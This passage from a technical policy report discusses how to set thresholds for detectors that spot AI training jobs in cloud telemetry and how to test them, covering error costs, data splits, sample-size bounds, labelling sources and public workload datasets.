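The regulator can't simply set the detector's threshold to 0.01, however, because Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they trained their classifiers. A score of 0.9 therefore means odds of about 9:1 only where the two are equally common. If one job in 1,000 is a large training run, the same score means odds of 9:999, or a chance of less than 1%. To flag jobs with a 1% chance of being large training runs, the regulator would then need a threshold of about 0.91. If a size filter first left equal numbers of training and other jobs, the right threshold would be 0.01.

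Costs differ between the main uses of a detector.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's first screening | Staff time, or a lost customer if the provider acts on the alert alone | A run goes unexamined, though the developer may still report it | Low for a private check, high for suspending or reporting a customer |
| Regulator's inquiry | Investigators' time and legal costs for the developer | An unreported model may escape the rules | Fairly low for opening an inquiry, within the limits of staff |
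| Treaty verification | An intrusive inspection, or a false accusation against a state | One hidden run may defeat the agreement | Very low for further technical checks, very high for an accusation |

Rahman and Tajdari's view that a provider would want a higher threshold than a regulator makes sense if an alert has consequences for the customer. But *Governing Through the Cloud* describes providers as a "first line of detection", focused on customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. With so few customers, a provider could review many alerts by hand, and a false alarm might lead to no more than a second look at the bill or a question to the customer. A low threshold would then be reasonable, as long as the provider didn't report anyone based on an alert alone.

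A regulator can do more harm with a false alarm than a provider can, and usually has fewer people to check it. If the office can open only 20 inquiries a year, it should take the 20 most suspicious cases, and the useful measure is how many of those turn out to be training. Earlier checks by providers help by raising the share of cases reaching the regulator that are training. A penalty should rest on evidence such as code, records or testimony, because even at 97% precision, three of every hundred developers accused would be innocent.

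It may also be better to wait than to act on the first alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for computer security, where responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. Waiting would suit a three-month training run better than a break-in that is over in minutes. When errors are clustered, more telemetry from the same job may add little, but a provider could use the time to gather other evidence.

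Misses matter most in treaty verification. Scher and Thiergart assume that the party trying to cheat is a well-resourced state. Such a state would choose whatever kind of training the detector is worst at finding, so the miss rate from a test collection is a poor guide.

Scher and Thiergart's standard is stricter than a low average miss rate. A data centre would have to show that, after all its checks, too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation. Suppose a country declares a million H100s, which provide 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, so verifying 99% of the total would still leave 88 million, enough for one such run.

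This lowers the threshold and raises the number of false alarms. A state that complied with the treaty would face repeated checks, each of which might expose commercial or military secrets, and it might eventually refuse further checks. The lowest threshold a treaty could sustain would therefore depend on how cheaply and discreetly inspectors could clear a false alarm.

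## How should a detector of unseen training jobs be tested?

A convincing test runs a finished detector, with its threshold fixed, on programs, customers, sites and dates that were not used to build it. It counts errors on whole jobs, separately for training and for each kind of non-training work. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp met all of these conditions, and few researchers could, because most of the necessary data belong to companies that don't publish them.

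### Deciding what counts as an error

The tester first has to define the target, which could be all training or only large training runs. The definition should also cover awkward cases, such as reinforcement learning and runs whose updates are discarded.

The next choice is the unit of decision, which could be a window, a job or a group of linked jobs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed 224 multi-node training sessions on a cluster of 504 GPUs. The data come from the months when developers used the cluster to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion weights, so a detector that flagged all 224 sessions would mostly have found the same training effort repeatedly.

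The protocol also has to state how long the detector may observe each job. Lablup notes that a data-loading problem during the Solar Open project made start-up take more than eight hours. With a one-hour limit, a tester might record a miss before such a job had updated any weights.

### What a random split can't show

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and 73% at least partly relied on information that a working system wouldn't have. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading this list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

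The simplest way to divide telemetry is to randomly assign windows to the training and test data. Each row of the table gives a stricter rule and the question it helps to answer.

| Keep on one side of the split | Question |
|---|---|
| All recordings of a job | Does the detector work on new jobs, or does it match recordings of the same run? |
| All versions of a program or model family | Does it recognise training in new programs? |
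| All jobs from a customer | Has it learned one customer's scripts and settings? |
| All jobs from a site | Does it depend on that site's chips, cooling or monitoring software? |
| All jobs after a certain date | Does it still work when software and workloads change? |

Rahman and Tajdari followed the first rule, while the MIT papers don't mention it. The second rule needs a definition of a family broad enough to keep, for example, all sizes of Qwen-2.5 on the same side.

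Arp and colleagues' experiment on Android apps shows why the source of the data matters. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and a well-known type of malware detector missed about 4% of the malicious ones. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, the detector missed 15%. One of the five features it most strongly associated with harmless apps was Google Play's web address, so it had partly learned where apps came from. The problem was easy to overlook because accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

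A training detector could take the same shortcut if all the training runs came from an AI company and all the simulations from a university. Holding out a site would help expose this, but only if that site contributed both kinds of work.

The date of a run can affect a detector's results even on a single GPU. Kimpson fitted a separate novelty detector to about four minutes of text generation from each of three runs on different days. On average, the detectors flagged 11% of the rest of the run they were fitted to and 29% of text generation from the other days.

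It makes sense to apply these rules one at a time, to find out which change worsens the detector's performance, and then all together. The combined test leaves much of the data unused. Suppose jobs are spread evenly across programs, sites and dates, and a tester holds out a fifth of the programs, a fifth of the sites and the last fifth of the dates. Of every 125 jobs, only 1 is new in all three respects and can be used for testing, while 64 are old in all three and can be used for training. The remaining 60 are mixed, such as a new program at an old site, and belong in neither set. Collecting a separate test set may be more practical than discarding nearly half the data.

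### Fixing the threshold first

Testing a detector requires separate data for developing it, setting its threshold and measuring its performance. If a tester picks the threshold that works best on the test data, nobody will be able to reproduce the result in use. Kimpson used recordings from earlier days for development, then set the threshold on one day's recordings and tested it on another's.

The false-alarm rate in a test can differ from the one the tester aimed for. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the calibration windows exceeded it. The detector flagged 9% of the idle windows from the calibration day, but only 0.1% of those from the test day, which was one day earlier. The calibration data contained only one run of text generation and one of idling.

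A very low false-alarm rate needs far more calibration data. One option is to set the threshold at the highest score among n independent non-training jobs. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1% is then 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 jobs. But a single training job mislabelled as non-training could raise this threshold to the level of real training. Kimpson's less extreme threshold was also vulnerable. Adding 18 training windows to the 340 calibration windows made the detector miss every window of a run in which training and inference shared the GPU.

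Everything else that affects the result should stay fixed too, including the features, the voting rule and the conditions for answering "cannot tell". Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing a complicated classifier with a simple one. Here, the simple one could be a rule that flags any job using more than 1,000 GPUs for a week. If the complicated one isn't clearly better than that rule, the provider doesn't need it.

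### How many jobs are enough?

Suppose a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, and the tester runs it on n independent non-training jobs. The chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. The same formula applies to misses if the n cases are training jobs.

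| Independent cases, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-training jobs with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it takes about 4,700 jobs, and with two, about 6,300.

For a continuous monitor, false alarms are counted per hour instead of per job. Kimpson's detector raised no alarms in 0.475 hours of text generation on the test day, which gives an upper bound of 3/0.475, or 6.3 false alarms an hour. The result is therefore compatible with about 150 false alarms a day.

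Rahman and Tajdari's collection has 40 inference programs. Even if a detector judged every one correctly, it could still misjudge up to 7% of all inference programs. More recordings of the same 40 wouldn't change this. If 5% of inference programs always look like training to the detector, the chance that a random sample of 40 includes none of them is 0.95^40, or about 13%. In that case, a tester with 1,000 windows from each program would have 40,000 correct answers. Treating these as independent would give an upper bound of 0.0075% on the error rate, when the true rate is more than 600 times higher.

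In practice, windows from one program are neither identical nor independent. If each program contributes m windows and ρ is the correlation between errors in two windows from the same program, the effective sample size is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40,000 windows, 1,000 from each program, and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 400.

Whether 3,000 jobs are enough depends on the claim being tested. If a tester draws them at random from one provider's records, the formula holds even when many of them run the same program, because popular programs appear in their true proportions. The resulting bound applies only to that provider and the period the records cover. To show that a detector misjudges at most 0.1% of unseen programs, a tester would need about 3,000 different programs, far more than any collection described so far contains.

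The miss rate for large training runs is even harder to estimate, because few developers carry out such runs. If a detector catches all of ten independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 26%. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 runs without a miss.

If a detector makes errors, one way to calculate an interval is to resample whole programs. Gargiulo and Kulp repeatedly drew 17 models at random from their 17, allowing repeats, and recalculated the detection rate each time. For ordinary training, the middle 95% of these rates ran from 94% to 100%. This method fails when a detector makes no errors, because every resample also has no errors and the interval has zero width. For 17 models, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 16% on the error rate.

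The tester should report misses, false alarms and "cannot tell" answers separately for each type of workload. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 2,700 rendering jobs and small experiments, but nine on 300 large inference services. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.3%, but the rate for the inference services is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 5.6% if the jobs are independent. A provider that has already filtered out small jobs needs the 3% figure.

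### Where the labels come from

Researchers know what their own test programs do, but nobody has recorded what most production jobs compute. Simakov, White and colleagues studied publicly funded US supercomputers from 2011 to 2017 and could name the application for about 39% of use (*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, 2018). For another 15.6%, they had a record of the program but couldn't match it to a known application. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) reports that for only 51% of computing time in 2014 and 2015, Blue Waters, another US supercomputer, had complete records of the software libraries that jobs used.

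Labeled jobs also differ from unlabeled ones. Simakov and colleagues report that 80–90% of the unmatched jobs ran user-written code. A test limited to named applications would leave out the kind of program that a detector of unseen training has to handle.

Four sources of labels are available, each with its own bias.

| Source | What it can establish | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | Which GPUs a job used, when and for whom | Users choose the job's name, which may mean nothing |
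| User declarations | The purpose of the job | Volunteers may not be typical, and a customer may have reasons to misdescribe the work |
| Binary matching | Whether the program file resembles known software | Common programs get labels and custom code doesn't |
| Hand audits | Whether the code updates weights | Auditors can examine only a few jobs and may disagree |

Scheduler records are best for establishing where a job begins and ends. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues matched readings from the Perlmutter supercomputer to jobs by time and machine. This showed which job produced each reading, but not whether the job was training.

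The SIREN trial on the LUMI supercomputer shows the limits of relying on volunteers. LUMI has about 200 active users a month, and 12 took part. Jakobsche and colleagues also warn against inferring a job's purpose from the software modules it loads, because some load by default and others come from copied job scripts.

Hand labelling doesn't remove all ambiguity. *Towards Cloud Efficiency with Large-scale Workload Characterization* (2024) describes how researchers sorted cloud workloads into six classes using the owners' descriptions. The researchers disagreed mostly about workloads that fitted several classes, and settled these cases by choosing the most generic class. Such a rule could mislabel a reinforcement-learning job as "inference".

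The training software's own logs would be better evidence. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that records how long each phase of training takes. A developer with such a system has a precise record of when weight updates happen. An auditor would have to trust that record or check it.

To limit these biases, a tester can first draw a random sample of jobs, then have auditors label them using every available source but without seeing the detector's scores. Some jobs will remain uncertain, and Arp and colleagues say that these must stay in the test data because removing them would make the test easier than real use. Suppose auditors can't label 30 of 3,000 jobs, and the detector flags six of those 30 but raises no false alarms on the rest. The tester should report a false-alarm rate between zero and about 0.2%.

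### A test set for large-model training

Small experiments can't replace large training runs. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared in a 60-node job but not in tests on two to four nodes. Bottlenecks like this change the telemetry because GPUs wait for data.

A test set needs complete multi-node training runs from several developers, including start-up, checkpoints, failures and restarts. It also needs readings from every GPU and a record of when updates happened. The non-training jobs should be just as large and include inference services with many users, batch jobs that read long prompts, and simulations that regularly exchange data between nodes. Every site should supply both training and non-training jobs, run on the same chips with the same monitoring software.

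Ordinary supercomputer records contain many jobs but few large ones. Cankur and colleagues analysed 75,703 GPU jobs from one month on Perlmutter, and 85% of them used a single node with four GPUs. The team had already excluded jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs from staff accounts and jobs that barely used their GPUs. Those filters suited a study of how researchers use the machine, but a deployed detector would also have to handle the excluded jobs.

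Several public resources cover part of what is needed:

- Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, published power readings for inference and for two training programs on up to 16 nodes, or 64 H100s. One program fine-tunes a language model and the other trains an image generator.
- *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) provides code for training models with up to 175 billion weights on 32 H200s while recording power, temperature and network traffic. Repeating the experiments takes five or six days.
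- AcmeTrace, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, including the pre-training of language models. *LM-SimBench* (2026) lists scheduler logs, resource monitoring and failure records among the contents of AcmeTrace and a similar collection from Alibaba. Vercellino and colleagues note that neither gives much detail about power.
- LLM-PowerTrace has far more labelled runs, but on at most four GPUs each. Wang and colleagues accept recordings from other groups and check them before publication, so the collection could grow.

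*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) comes closer to a realistic mixture of workloads. It uses 31 days of per-second readings from an academic cluster that ran training, batch inference and online services. The cluster's scheduler records include job names, which are a weak basis for labels.

The companies that run the largest clusters have the best data. Vercellino and colleagues report that these companies rarely disclose it because they consider it commercially sensitive. Five organisations shared one monitoring system at the cluster Lablup studied, so several companies can at least pool such data among themselves. A provider could also keep its telemetry private, let an outside evaluator run a frozen detector on it, and publish only the error counts. The evaluator would need to draw the sample and check the labels, because a provider that chose the jobs could make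 the test easy.

### Testing after deployment

Workloads change, so test results go out of date. On Summit, a classifier's accuracy on familiar kinds of job fell sharply within months. Ansari warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

A provider can estimate the current false-alarm rate by drawing a new random sample each month and labelling it. Random samples are much less useful for finding misses. If one job in 1,000 is a large training run and the detector misses 10% of these runs, only about one unflagged job in 10,000 is a miss. Auditors would have to examine about 30,000 unflagged jobs for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. They can improve their chances by examining more of the large jobs and those just below the threshold for flagging, but they would need to correct for this when estimating the overall miss rate.

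Running known training jobs is a more direct way to check for misses. Kimpson recommends including some that are hard to distinguish from permitted work. After the 18 windows of training had raised the threshold, the detector still flagged more than 99% of the windows in which training had the GPU to itself, so testing only that kind of job would not have revealed a problem. A provider could also test small fine-tuning runs, reinforcement learning and training that shares a GPU with inference. These jobs cost little to run, but they can't show how the detector performs on a run across thousands of GPUs.

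Some warning signs can be spotted without labels, such as a sudden change in the share of jobs near the threshold, the number of "cannot tell" answers or the alerts from one program. These signs don't show whether the detector has become less accurate. New chips, drivers or inference software are also good reasons to repeat the full test.

If the provider retrains the detector on jobs from an audit, it can no longer use those jobs as test data and needs a fresh sample to test the new version. Public test sets also become less reliable over time. Arp and colleagues point out that researchers gradually adapt their methods to well-known datasets, even without training on the test portion, and recommend adding more recent data.
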